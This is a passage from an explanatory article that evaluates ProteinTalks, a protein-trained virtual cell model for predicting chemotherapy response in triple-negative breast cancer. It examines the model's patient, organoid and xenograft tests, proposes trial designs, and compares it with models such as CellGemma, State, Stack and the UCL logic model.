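The other, more serious difference is that a biopsy, unlike the cell lines, includes immune cells, blood vessels and connective tissue, which the mass spectrometer measures together with the cancer cells. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Proteogenomic decoding of chemotherapy resistance in patients with triple‑negative breast cancer*, show how much the other cells can matter. They followed 50 patients who had similar chemotherapy before surgery. In 19 of them (38%), the surgeons found no remaining cancer, which doctors call a pathological complete response. The researchers had enough data to sort 41 of the tumours into five groups by their genes, RNA and proteins. In the group with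 the most immune activity, five of nine patients had a complete response. Two other groups had nine patients in total, and none of them had a complete response.

A model could therefore predict outcomes fairly well just by detecting immune cells in the biopsy. ProteinTalks can't have learned to do this from its cell lines, but it could have learned it from the patients' records if the team used them for further training. Sun and colleagues hint at something like this in the preprint's abstract, where they write that combining the model with clinical data "enhances the prognosis prediction of breast cancer patients".

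If the team trained on patient records, the score should come from patients left out of that training. It would also help to compare three forecasts: one from clinical information alone, one that adds the biopsy proteins, and one that also adds ProteinTalks' output. Only an improvement from the second to the third would show that anything learned from drug-treated cell lines carries over to patients.

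Ideally, the test patients should also come from different hospitals, because findings of this kind often weaken when researchers test them elsewhere. In Lee and colleagues' patients, 14% of tumours whose proteins suggested active oestrogen signalling had a complete response, compared with 48% of the rest. In a second group of patients, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been chance. In a third, patients with such tumours relapsed significantly sooner. The ProteinTalks analysis has the advantage of ten times as many patients as Lee and colleagues' study, but the news reports don't mention a separate group for checking the result.

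Lee and colleagues also found that, within one subtype, tumours that survived chemotherapy had more AKR1C2, a close relative of AKR1C3. The chemotherapy included a taxane, the same drug family as docetaxel. This is only a correlation, in a different enzyme and a small group of patients, but it makes a role for such enzymes in real tumours, as well as in cells grown in dishes, somewhat more plausible.

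### Who does well, and who does better on which drug?

Cancer researchers call a result prognostic if it identifies patients who will do well or badly, and predictive if it identifies patients who will do better on drug A than on drug B. A doctor needs a predictive result to choose a drug.

Suppose a model gives each tumour a high or low score. The table shows the share of patients who would have a complete response in two imaginary cases:

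| Case | Score | On drug A | On drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic only | High | 60% | 50% |
| Prognostic only | Low | 30% | 20% |
| Predictive | High | 60% | 40% |
| Predictive | Low | 30% | 50% |

In the prognostic case, every patient should get drug A, but in the predictive case, patients with low scores should get drug B. If every patient in the records received drug A, the records show only that 60% of patients with high scores and 30% of those with low scores responded. These numbers are the same in both cases, so data from more patients on drug A would not help to distinguish them.

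The 501 patients probably come close to this situation. Abel doesn't list their drugs, but Lee and colleagues describe two families, anthracyclines and taxanes, as the backbone of chemotherapy for TNBC. If most of the 501 received drugs from these families, the analysis mainly supports a prognostic claim. Some may have received other drugs, but their doctors would have had reasons for choosing those. A frail patient might get a gentler drug and do badly because she was frail, which would make the drug look worse than it is.

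A prognostic model can still be useful, because doctors might watch patients with a poor outlook more closely or offer them a place in a trial.

Predictive markers for TNBC have been disappointing so far. Platinum drugs should work well against basal-like tumours, which often repair DNA poorly, but Lee and colleagues note that platinum given after surgery did not benefit patients with these tumours in the EA1131 trial. The American Society of Clinical Oncology does not recommend any molecular marker for predicting chemotherapy response in early TNBC because the evidence is too weak.

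The ProteinTalks team could look for predictive evidence fairly cheaply by using a finished trial that randomly assigned patients to drug A or drug B. If the trial kept its biopsies in a usable state, the team could run the model on them without any further training, then check whether patients did better when they had been assigned the drug that the model ranked higher for them.

### Three patients and 3,000 compounds

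For the second test, the team used living cells taken from three people with TNBC before treatment. The model searched about 3,000 compounds, all approved or in clinical trials, for the most promising options for each person. According to Abel, it picked the drugs the three patients had received, and those drugs had worked. It also recommended three compounds that did better than the standard treatment in experiments on the patients' cells. Abel doesn't make clear whether this was one compound per patient or three that worked for all of them.

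Three successes out of three are compatible with a mediocre model. If the true success rate were 37%, three successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard (one-sided), the result therefore rules out only success rates below 37%. Ruling out rates below 90% would take 29 successes in a row.

Even that calculation favours the model, because it treats the three as a random sample of patients. They were people whose cells survived in the laboratory and whose treatment had worked, so the test can't show whether the model would have identified a treatment that would fail. A model that recommended standard TNBC chemotherapy to everybody would have matched all three patients.

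What counted as picking a drug also matters. Naming the one right drug out of 3,000 would be remarkable, but including it in a list of 200 would be much less so, particularly since standard chemotherapies kill most cancer cells in a dish and the model may have trained on those drugs. The most useful additional information would be the full ranking for each of the three patients, which would show how far the rankings differed. If they were nearly identical, the model was identifying strong drugs rather than matching drugs to people.

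### Why a lower dose in a dish need not mean a better drug

La Nueva España reports that some of the candidates were more potent than standard chemotherapy, meaning they were active at lower doses. Potency matters less to a patient than whether a drug can reach an effective concentration in the tumour without causing too much harm elsewhere.

The drug that is most potent against a patient's cells may not be the best treatment. Suppose drug X halves the cells' growth at a concentration of 10 units and drug Y does so at 1,000, making X a hundred times as potent. If patients can tolerate only 5 units of X in their blood but 5,000 of Y, then Y can reach five times the concentration it needs and X only half. Blood proteins can also bind much of a drug before it reaches the tumour, and a compound that is very potent against cancer cells may be just as potent against bone marrow.

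The drugs may also differ in their maximum effect, which a comparison of doses alone can't show. One might stop cells from growing at a tiny dose but never kill them, while another needs a higher dose but kills nearly all of them. Some laboratories use a score that separates these effects. Smabers, Wensink and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Derived Organoids Predict Treatment Response in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, used a scale on which 1 means normal growth, 0 means that growth has stopped, and negative values mean that cells are dying.

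The candidates were compared with one chemotherapy in a dish, but patients with early TNBC usually receive several drugs, including pembrolizumab. A compound that works better than the chemotherapy alone may not work better than the whole combination in a person.

### How well do organoids forecast patients' responses?

The team checked its candidates on organoids grown from patients' tumours, according to La Nueva España. Organoids are a better test than another cell line, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on how much better.

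Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Patient‐derived tumor organoids exhibit high predictive accuracy and clinical promise across cancers*, reviewed 54 studies covering 17 types of cancer and pooled the results of 31. Organoids had responded to the same treatment as the patient in 91% of cases where the patient's tumour shrank, and had failed to respond in 79% of cases where it did not.

The reliability of a positive result, like the model's own accuracy, depends on how often the drug works. At these rates, roughly three quarters of positive results would be right for a drug that helps 40 patients in 100, but fewer than one in five would be right for an unusual compound that helps only 5. Most organoid studies test standard drugs, which work fairly often, so a positive result is probably less reliable for a surprising candidate from a list of 3,000 than it is in those studies.

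The pooled figures may also be somewhat too high. Li and colleagues found that the studies used very different cut-offs for calling an organoid sensitive, and that agreement between organoids' and patients' responses ranged from 53% to 100%. Smabers and colleagues point out that many earlier studies were small, used large pieces of tumour instead of needle biopsies, and didn't fix a cut-off in advance.

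Their own study, OPTIC, avoided several of these problems. They took biopsies from people with advanced colorectal cancer before treatment, and the people who judged the patients' responses did not know the organoid results. They also used a cut-off from earlier work. For a common pair of chemotherapies, 5-fluorouracil and oxaliplatin, 78% of the positive predictions and 80% of the negative ones were correct. These results are interesting, but they come from an interim analysis of only 42 organoid cultures.

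Only 107 of 205 biopsies (52%) produced an organoid culture, although the rate rose from 22% in the early years to 75% in 2023. If slow-growing tumours are less likely to form organoids, a test on organoids provides weaker evidence about patients with those tumours.

Results also vary by drug. The review *Clinical Translation of Patient‐Derived Organoids* describes an earlier colorectal study in which organoids correctly predicted response to irinotecan-based treatments in over 80% of cases. Their results did not correlate with patients' responses to 5-fluorouracil with oxaliplatin, although organoid predictions for that pair later worked in OPTIC. Laboratory details may explain some of this. For their oxaliplatin tests, Smabers and colleagues removed an antioxidant from the liquid that feeds the organoids, and such chemicals can neutralise platinum drugs. Researchers testing a new compound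 would not have this kind of experience to draw on.

Krigel (2026), in *Can Mini Organs Help Predict Breast Tumors' Response to Therapy?*, describes a breast cancer study from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) that resembles the ProteinTalks screen. The researchers took an organoid that resisted platinum chemotherapy combined with a PARP inhibitor, and tested 386 compounds on it directly. They found two promising options, a compound called ABT-263 and a class of drugs called HSP90 inhibitors. They linked the HSP90 finding to a subset of trial patients who had responded better to such inhibitors. However, the organoids had no blood vessels or immune cells, and the study did not test whether patients do better when organoids guide their treatment.

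The UCSF study suggests that ProteinTalks could help by narrowing the list of compounds to test. A laboratory can test a few hundred compounds on a patient's cells, but a small biopsy may not supply enough cells to test 3,000. A model that reliably cut the list to 100 would be valuable even if many of those failed. To show that ProteinTalks can do this, the team would need to test randomly chosen compounds alongside the recommended ones and compare how often each group worked.

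Doctors have occasionally used organoid results to choose treatments. Li and colleagues list a study in which six people with colorectal cancer received one of two experimental drugs after organoid testing. Two were stable for a while, but the cancer progressed in all six. This is the closest precedent for giving a patient an unusual compound because it worked on her cells, and the result is discouraging. But this sample is also tiny, and no successes in six patients is compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%.

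### Tumours grown in mice

The preprint's abstract also mentions a test on patient-derived xenografts, which are human tumours growing in mice. Sun and colleagues write that ProteinTalks "predicts potential responses to drugs" in these xenografts, but don't give the number of tumours or drugs, or the accuracy.

Unlike cells in a dish, these tumours have a blood supply, and the animal's liver processes the drug. *Rogue breast tumor proteins point to potential drug therapies* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2017) reports that 22 of 24 breast tumours kept the genetic and protein features of their type after researchers moved them into mice. But a tumour can keep these features and still respond differently to a drug, so this result doesn't show how often responses in mice predict those in patients.

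Mice used for this purpose usually lack a working immune system, because they would otherwise reject human tissue. Mouse cells also grow into the tumour and can distort protein measurements. Li and colleagues add that the method has a low success rate and often takes too long to help the patient who supplied the tumour. The method is therefore more useful for checking the model than for guiding treatment.

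### Was this the first test "in a clinical scenario"?

Guo's claim that ProteinTalks was the first is true only with narrow definitions of "virtual cell" and "clinical scenario".

Researchers had already tested models of drug response on patient data. *PERCEPTION predicts patient response* (2024) presents a model that, like ProteinTalks, was built from drug tests on cell lines, but using RNA. It successfully predicted responses in two clinical trials, one in breast cancer and one in the blood cancer multiple myeloma. PERCEPTION doesn't simulate how a cell changes over time, so Guo could reasonably say that it isn't a virtual cell. That is harder to say of the University College London model that Ralls describes, which simulates how the parts of a tumour cell switch one another on and off. Its makers checked it against 31 trial patients.

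A group at Peking University Cancer Hospital also planned a similar test. A three-year-old entry on the trial listing site MedPath describes a study of 25 people that would compare computed drug responses with those in a real trial. The participants have TNBC, according to Syfrah, another listing site. Neither listing includes results, so the study may never have produced any.

"Clinical scenario" is also generous, because ProteinTalks analysed samples from patients whose doctors had chosen treatments without using it. NEWSru.co.il more cautiously describes the tests as a check on whether the model can transfer what it learned from cell cultures to more complex biological systems. A fair version of Guo's claim is that ProteinTalks is probably the first virtual cell model that was both trained on protein changes over time and tested on patients' samples.

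### What would a proper trial look like?

A sensible first step would be a study like OPTIC, in which the model makes predictions but doesn't influence treatment. The team would finalise the model and its cut-offs, then take a biopsy from each patient and record a prediction for the drug she is about to receive. Doctors would later judge her response without seeing the prediction. For OPTIC, Smabers and colleagues calculated that they needed 85 patients with complete results, and planned to enrol 193 because they expected to lose over half, largely to failed cultures. A ProteinTalks study might lose fewer, since measuring proteins in a biopsy doesn't require the cells to grow.

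The forecasts could cover proteins as well as outcomes. Lee and colleagues compared proteins before and after chemotherapy in 22 patients, using tumour tissue that remained at surgery. Similar samples would show whether the protein changes ProteinTalks predicts occur in people, although only patients whose cancer survived treatment have tumour left to measure.

This step would show whether the model's predictions are accurate, but not whether using them helps patients. Testing that requires a trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment guided by the model or treatment chosen without it.

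It would be better for a trial of the model to enrol people with advanced TNBC whose cancer has grown despite an antibody-drug conjugate, and who could reasonably receive any of several chemotherapies. Doctors currently choose between these drugs with little evidence, so following the model would not deny anyone a treatment known to be better. Early TNBC is harder to start with because standard treatment already includes most of the useful chemotherapies, and leaving one out because of an unproven model could deprive a patient of her chance of a cure.

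The trial would compare the model's choice of drug with the doctor's. Every patient would have a biopsy, and her doctor would write down a preferred drug before seeing the model's choice. If the two choices agreed, she would get that drug. If they differed, she would be randomly assigned one of them.

Randomising only the patients for whom the doctor and the model choose different treatments makes the trial much smaller. Suppose 20% of these patients would respond to the doctor's choice and 35% to the model's. The trial would then need about 270 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it randomised everybody and the choices agreed half the time, the overall difference would shrink to 7.5 percentage points, and the trial would need about 1,000 patients. For the smaller trial, researchers would still have to test about 540 patients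 to find those 270.

The main outcome could be the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Researchers should also record overall survival, side effects and quality of life. They should count everyone they randomised, including patients who never received the assigned drug, and report how many biopsies failed to produce a prediction. They should also record how long the test delays treatment. As a rough standard, the University of Virginia reports that one of its teams can get drug-test results from breast tumour organoids in 14 days. A more accurate test that took two months would be of little use to someone with a fast-growing cancer.

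This design would test only the model's choices among established chemotherapies. The unusual compounds from the 3,000-compound screen need separate trials, starting with small ones to find a safe dose and see whether any tumours shrink. Later trials could follow the design of I-SPY 2.2, which UCSF leads. According to Krigel, that trial tests several treatments at once in people with early, high-risk breast cancer and uses measurable features of each tumour to personalise treatment. A ProteinTalks score could be one such feature, provided that some patients with a favourable score for a compound still get the standard treatment for comparison.

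## How does it compare with other computer models of cancer cells?

ProteinTalks was trained on fewer cell lines and drugs than many comparable models, but its data showed more directly what each drug did to the cells. Google DeepMind and the Arc Institute have instead trained models on enormous collections of RNA data. Other teams start from a tumour's DNA or measure proteins in different ways. Most of these models have done well when tested in the laboratory or on patient records, but every team used a different test.

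### CellGemma

Google DeepMind released CellGemma on 1 December 2026. It predicts how a drug, an immune signal or an alteration to a gene will change gene activity in a human cell. The company trained it on more than 564 million cell states, each a record of gene activity in a cell, according to its announcement, Google's *CellGemma*.

CellGemma is an adapted language model. Its vocabulary has a word for each of nearly 20,000 human genes, so it can read a cell as a "sentence" that lists the active genes in order of activity. For a drug, it also reads the chemical structure. It then lists the genes whose activity it predicts will rise or fall compared with the average response.

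CellGemma's most important design choice is probably that it takes the average response as given and predicts only deviations from it, because the average is the simple baseline that earlier models had trouble beating. MeteoWeb's *CellGemma di Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the model recovered 49% of the obtainable signal across 32 tests, some of them on new cell lines or on drugs that work in unfamiliar ways. The average alone recovered 33%. The best earlier general-purpose model, which Xataka's *Durante años ningún modelo de IA ha sido capaz de entender* identifies as TxPert, recovered 31%. The failures of 2025 therefore seem to come more from how researchers designed those models than from a limit on what large models can do.

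### What does more data of a less direct kind buy?

The figure of 564 million exaggerates CellGemma's advantage, since many cells from the same dish are very similar. The number of different experiments is more informative. After the initial training, DeepMind tuned the model on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. That is about 13 times as many cell lines and 130 times as many treatments as ProteinTalks had, although CellGemma's treatments include immune signals and gene alterations as well as drugs.

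This breadth should help most with unfamiliar cells and drugs, because a new tumour is more likely to resemble one of 235 cell lines than one of 18, and a new drug is more likely to resemble one in the training data.

However, more RNA data can't reveal protein changes that leave the RNA unchanged. CellGemma also predicts gene activity, whereas a doctor needs to know whether the cancer cells will die. Predicting cell death from gene activity takes a further step, which introduces its own errors. The ProteinTalks project measured both proteins and cell survival, so its model could learn the link between them directly.

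DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania tested CellGemma on a problem in immunotherapy. CAR T cells are immune cells that researchers engineer to attack any cell with a chosen protein on its surface, in this case GPNMB, so they can't destroy tumour cells that have too little of it. To find drugs that would raise GPNMB in three thyroid cancer cell lines, the researchers used the model to simulate the effects of 15,000 compounds and of silencing nearly 20,000 genes. According to Xataka, the team discarded toxic options and kept compounds whose predicted effect matched that of silencing the compound's known target.

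They then tested five compounds in the laboratory that were not in the training data. Three raised GPNMB on the cell surface and helped the CAR T cells kill the cancer cells, MeteoWeb reports. NVP-BHG712 raised GPNMB in all three cell lines and improved killing in two, while marimastat and DMH-1 worked in only one line.

Three out of five is promising, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and none of the accounts mentions a comparison with randomly chosen compounds. A compound can also work for a reason the model did not capture. Marimastat blocks enzymes that cut other proteins, including some at the cell surface, so it may have worked partly by stopping those enzymes from cutting GPNMB off, which would not show up in RNA.

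### State and Stack

The Arc Institute's models also use RNA. One of them, State, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it makes predictions for sets of cells instead of single ones. Its developers trained it on over 100 million cells that had undergone an intervention. They report in *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* that it distinguished the effects of different interventions more than 30% better on large datasets. But Cole and colleagues found that a fairly simple network could sometimes match it.

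The Arc Institute's *Stack* (2026) can make predictions for a type of cell without any experiments on that type. It was first trained on 149 million cells from hundreds of tissues and diseases, then on 55 million more to teach it to use one set of cells as a prompt for another. For example, a researcher can give it immune cells treated with a drug and untreated cells from the lining of the lung, and it will predict how the lung cells would respond to the drug.

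The institute used Stack to predict about 20,000 combinations of cell type, tissue and intervention, most of which nobody has measured. It tested a few of these predictions in the laboratory, mainly the responses of lining cells to immune signals. The predictions captured real differences between cell types but were less accurate than experiments.

The Arc Institute recommends State for researchers with large sets of perturbation data, and Stack for patient samples and other cases where perturbation experiments aren't feasible. ProteinTalks is trained more like State, but its team wants to use it on patients' tumours, where the institute would recommend Stack. With a protein version of Stack's method, researchers could treat a cell line with a drug, then use the result as a prompt to predict the response of a biopsy that is too small to test. This would still depend on the cell line responding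 somewhat like the tumour.

### Models that start from DNA

DrugCell, which a team at the University of California San Diego published in 2020, predicts drug response from a tumour's mutations and a drug's chemical structure. Its neural network is arranged to match the known organisation of the cell into subsystems, so researchers can see which subsystems a prediction depends on. According to Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News' *AI Reportedly Matches Tumors to Best Drug Combinations*, DrugCell was trained on more than 500,000 pairings of 1,235 cell lines with 684 drugs. That is over 200 times as many survival results as ProteinTalks would have had if each treatment had been tested once on each cell line.

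DrugCell's makers also used it to design drug pairs, and confirmed some in cells and in human tumours growing in mice. But co-author Jisoo Park warned that 1,200 cell lines were "not representative of the full heterogeneity of cancer". This concern applies much more strongly to ProteinTalks, which used 18 cell lines.

University College London's model of TNBC, published in October 2026, was built from 191 research papers, without training on patient data. The researchers used the papers to map 142 genes, proteins and cell processes, with 379 links showing which ones switch others on or off. Each item can be off, low or fully on. To simulate a patient's tumour, they use its DNA to identify the mutated genes, fix those genes at the appropriate level, add the treatment and let the effects spread through the map. For instance, a disabled *BRCA1* gene stays off, which weakens DNA repair and makes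 the simulated cells more vulnerable to drugs that damage DNA. The program then predicts whether the cells die and whether they keep multiplying.

The team adjusted the map until it reproduced all 160 laboratory results from another 33 papers, so that perfect score shows only that the map fits those results. Its correct predictions for 23 of the 31 trial patients are stronger evidence. It predicted that 14 patients would have a complete response, and ten of them did. Picking 14 of the 31 patients at random would do that well only about 1% of the time, so the map's predictions are probably better than chance. With so few patients, though, its true accuracy could be between about 57% and 86%.

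The 31 patients came from PARTNER, a trial that randomly assigned 559 people to chemotherapy with or without the drug olaparib. According to *The PARTNER trial of neoadjuvant olaparib with chemotherapy in triple-negative breast cancer*, 51% had a complete response with olaparib and 52% without it. The rate among the 31 patients was 45%, so they were fairly typical. Because olaparib made no overall difference, the trial offers little chance to show that a model can match patients to the better of two treatments.

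The team also used the model to look for extra drugs for the 13 patients whose poor response it had correctly predicted. They switched off each gene in turn in the model and found at least one helpful target for 12 of the patients, Ralls reports. The model predicted a complete response for ten, eight with one added drug and two with a pair. These results are only simulated, whereas the ProteinTalks team tested its suggestions on patients' cells.

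The remaining tumour contained three groups of cancer cells with different gene activity. When the researchers simulated the groups separately, they found targets in each that they had missed in the tumour as a whole. ProteinTalks could easily have the same problem, because its biopsy measurements average over all the cells.

A doctor can trace every step of the UCL model, which is a big advantage over a neural network. But the UCL model can't include a mechanism that nobody has published, and it leaves out immune cells and the newer antibody-drug conjugates. ProteinTalks could learn an unpublished pattern from its measurements, but it would be much harder to check whether the pattern was real.

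### Other models that use proteins

The closest forerunner in breast cancer is *Deciphering the signaling network of breast cancer improves drug sensitivity prediction*, a study of how cells switch proteins on and off. Tognetti, Gabor and colleagues (2021) exposed 62 breast cancer cell lines and five lines from healthy tissue to a growth signal, with or without one of five drugs. They measured 34 markers over an hour in more than 80 million individual cells, then fitted a separate set of differential equations to each line, much as the melanoma researchers had done for one line.

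No two cell lines responded to the drugs in the same way. The differences didn't correspond directly to any of the mutations the researchers checked, or to the starting amounts of the main signalling proteins. This is a good reason to measure cells after treatment, as the ProteinTalks team did.

The equations also predicted drug sensitivity better than the leading RNA method, but only for drugs that act on the linked proteins PI3K and mTOR. Two of the five drugs in the experiment act on these proteins, so the advantage may depend on using drugs that disturb the relevant part of the cell. The 63 drugs in the ProteinTalks data disturb far more of the cell, but the ProteinTalks team didn't measure the early changes that Tognetti and colleagues recorded.

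VirTues, from a group of Swiss universities, uses images that show where proteins are in tumour tissue. It learned from patient samples, with a core set of 3,102 patients and 146 markers, according to ICT&health's *AI-model maakt 'virtueel weefsel' voor precisiebehandeling kanker*. In TNBC, it predicted complete responses to chemotherapy with immunotherapy better than several existing methods. It also sorted a separate group of TNBC patients by how long they lived without the disease. VirTues can take into account the immune cells missing from the ProteinTalks training data, but it didn't learn from experiments that tested many drugs on the same cells.

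| Model | Input | Method | Output | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinTalks | Protein amounts | Neural ODE | Drug response | Records of 501 patients; compounds tested on three patients' cells |
| CellGemma | Gene activity and drug structure | Language model | Changes in gene activity | Three of five chosen compounds worked in thyroid cancer lines |
| State | Gene activity | Transformer | Changes in gene activity | Comparisons on large existing datasets |
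| Stack | Gene activity, with other cells as a prompt | Transformer | Gene activity under new conditions | Laboratory check of some responses to immune signals |
| UCL model | Mutations and gene copy numbers | Logic rules from research papers | Cell death and growth | Outcomes of 31 trial patients |
| DrugCell | Mutations and drug structure | Neural network that follows cell subsystems | Drug response | Drug pairs tested in human tumours in mice |
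| Tognetti and colleagues | Signalling markers in the first hour | Differential equations for each line | Drug sensitivity | Similar links between mutations and response in human tumours in mice |
| VirTues | Protein images of tumour tissue | Transformer | Treatment response and survival | Separate group of TNBC patients |

### Why the scores can't be ranked

ProteinTalks scored 88%, the UCL model 74% and CellGemma 49%, but these figures measure different things. The 88% is probably for cells in a dish, while the 74% is for patients. The 74% may well be the more impressive result, because patients' outcomes depend on much more than the cancer cells.

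CellGemma's 49% compares the correlation between its predicted and the measured changes in gene activity with the highest correlation that noisy data allow. It is not the percentage of predictions that were correct. For example, if noise limited the best possible correlation to 0.6, a score of 49% would mean a correlation of roughly 0.29. Google also says CellGemma captures nearly 50% more signal than the average response. This is a separate figure, which reflects that CellGemma's score of 48.9% is about one and a half times the average response's 32.7%.

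Subtracting each model's baseline doesn't make their scores comparable, because the points measure different things. The UCL model beat its baseline by 19 percentage points, each representing one patient in a hundred, while CellGemma beat the average by 16 points, each representing 1% of the obtainable signal.

### What would a fair comparison hold constant?

Researchers should test every model on the same cells, drugs, doses and held-out data, and score them all in the same way. *CellMSA* (2026) includes a small example of this kind of comparison. It describes a method for converting a cell's gene activity into a compact list of numbers. Its developers compared CellMSA with the equivalent parts of State and Stack, and with the original gene activity, using four cell lines and 100 gene alterations. They fed the output of each method, and the original gene activity, into the same prediction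 network. CellMSA scored best, and because nothing else varied, the improvement must have come from how it represented the cells.

This is harder for models that need different kinds of data. Researchers would need cell lines with DNA, RNA and protein measurements as well as drug results. The breast cancer lines that Tognetti and colleagues used would be a good start. The team measured 9,031 proteins in untreated cells, other groups had already recorded the lines' mutations and gene activity, and 48 of the lines have results for 334 drugs. Researchers would have to exclude any of the 18 lines that ProteinTalks trained on. They would also have to retrain DrugCell, since its 1,235 lines probably include many of the same ones.

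All the models would then need to make the same prediction, such as which of two drugs kills more cells from a particular line. CellGemma, State and Stack would each need a small extra network, trained on the same results, to predict survival from gene activity.

This would show which complete system works best, but not why. To find out why, researchers would again have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving a neural ODE and a transformer the same proteins.

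### The case for combining proteins and gene activity

A model that used both RNA and protein data might do better than one that used either alone, because RNA data covers many more cells and drugs, and protein data is closer to what drugs act on. The UCL team expects that adding data on gene activity and proteins would improve its own model.

Measuring proteins in untreated cells may add only modestly to what gene activity already predicts. GenomeWeb's *Proteomic Map of Hundreds of Cancer Cell Lines Helps Discover New Biomarkers* describes how Gonçalves and colleagues searched more than 4 million drug-protein pairs. They found 7,698 possible links, but after further filtering, only 108 remained that gene activity alone couldn't predict. Protein measurements taken after treatment could add more.

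*Beyond the Transcriptome* (2026) suggests a good way to test whether a second kind of data helps. Its model combines gene activity with data on chromatin, the packaging of DNA that affects which genes a cell can switch on. When the researchers paired cells with the wrong chromatin data, one measure of accuracy fell for all 18 altered genes they tested. A team that added protein data to an RNA model could run a similar test by giving the model data from the wrong cell line. If the predictions stayed just as accurate, the model would not be using protein information specific to each cell line.

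The main risk is overfitting, because adding RNA data from the same 18 cell lines would give a model more measurements to fit but no new cell lines. A model would probably do better if it trained first on RNA data from hundreds of cell lines, then on the ProteinTalks data to learn how the proteins respond.

### Three data pillars and repeated experiments

Guo's group wants to combine even more kinds of information. In their plan for a virtual yeast cell, Qian and colleagues describe three "data pillars":

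- prior knowledge, such as published biochemistry and known links between genes;
- static architecture, meaning where molecules are in the cell and how they fit together;
- dynamic states, meaning how the cell's molecules change after an intervention.

ProteinTalks relies mainly on dynamic states, and the UCL model almost entirely on prior knowledge. None of the models in the table has much information about architecture inside the cell. VirTues comes closest, but it maps tissue rather than the inside of cells.

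The group also plans to use the model to help choose the next experiments. Researchers could train ten slightly different versions on the same data and compare their predictions. If the ten predictions for cell survival range from 20% to 25% for drug A but from 5% to 90% for drug B, testing drug B will probably improve the model more. The researchers would run that experiment, add the result to the training data and repeat. Eventually, robots would do much of the laboratory work.

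For the first round, the group chose a varied set of yeast strains from 969 natural ones and grew them with different nutrients, temperatures and chemicals. They measured proteins at six time points for each intervention, producing more than 15,000 protein profiles, over twice the estimated number for ProteinTalks. They also measured growth and the small molecules that cells make and use.

Yeast can't show which drug will work against a breast tumour, but the same method could improve ProteinTalks. Choosing cell lines for variety, as the group did with the yeast strains, would probably favour adding new TNBC lines over testing more drugs on the same 18. But the researchers shouldn't choose experiments based only on where versions of the model disagree. If all ten versions had learned the same wrong pattern from those 18 lines, they would agree, and the researchers might skip the experiment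 that would have exposed the mistake.
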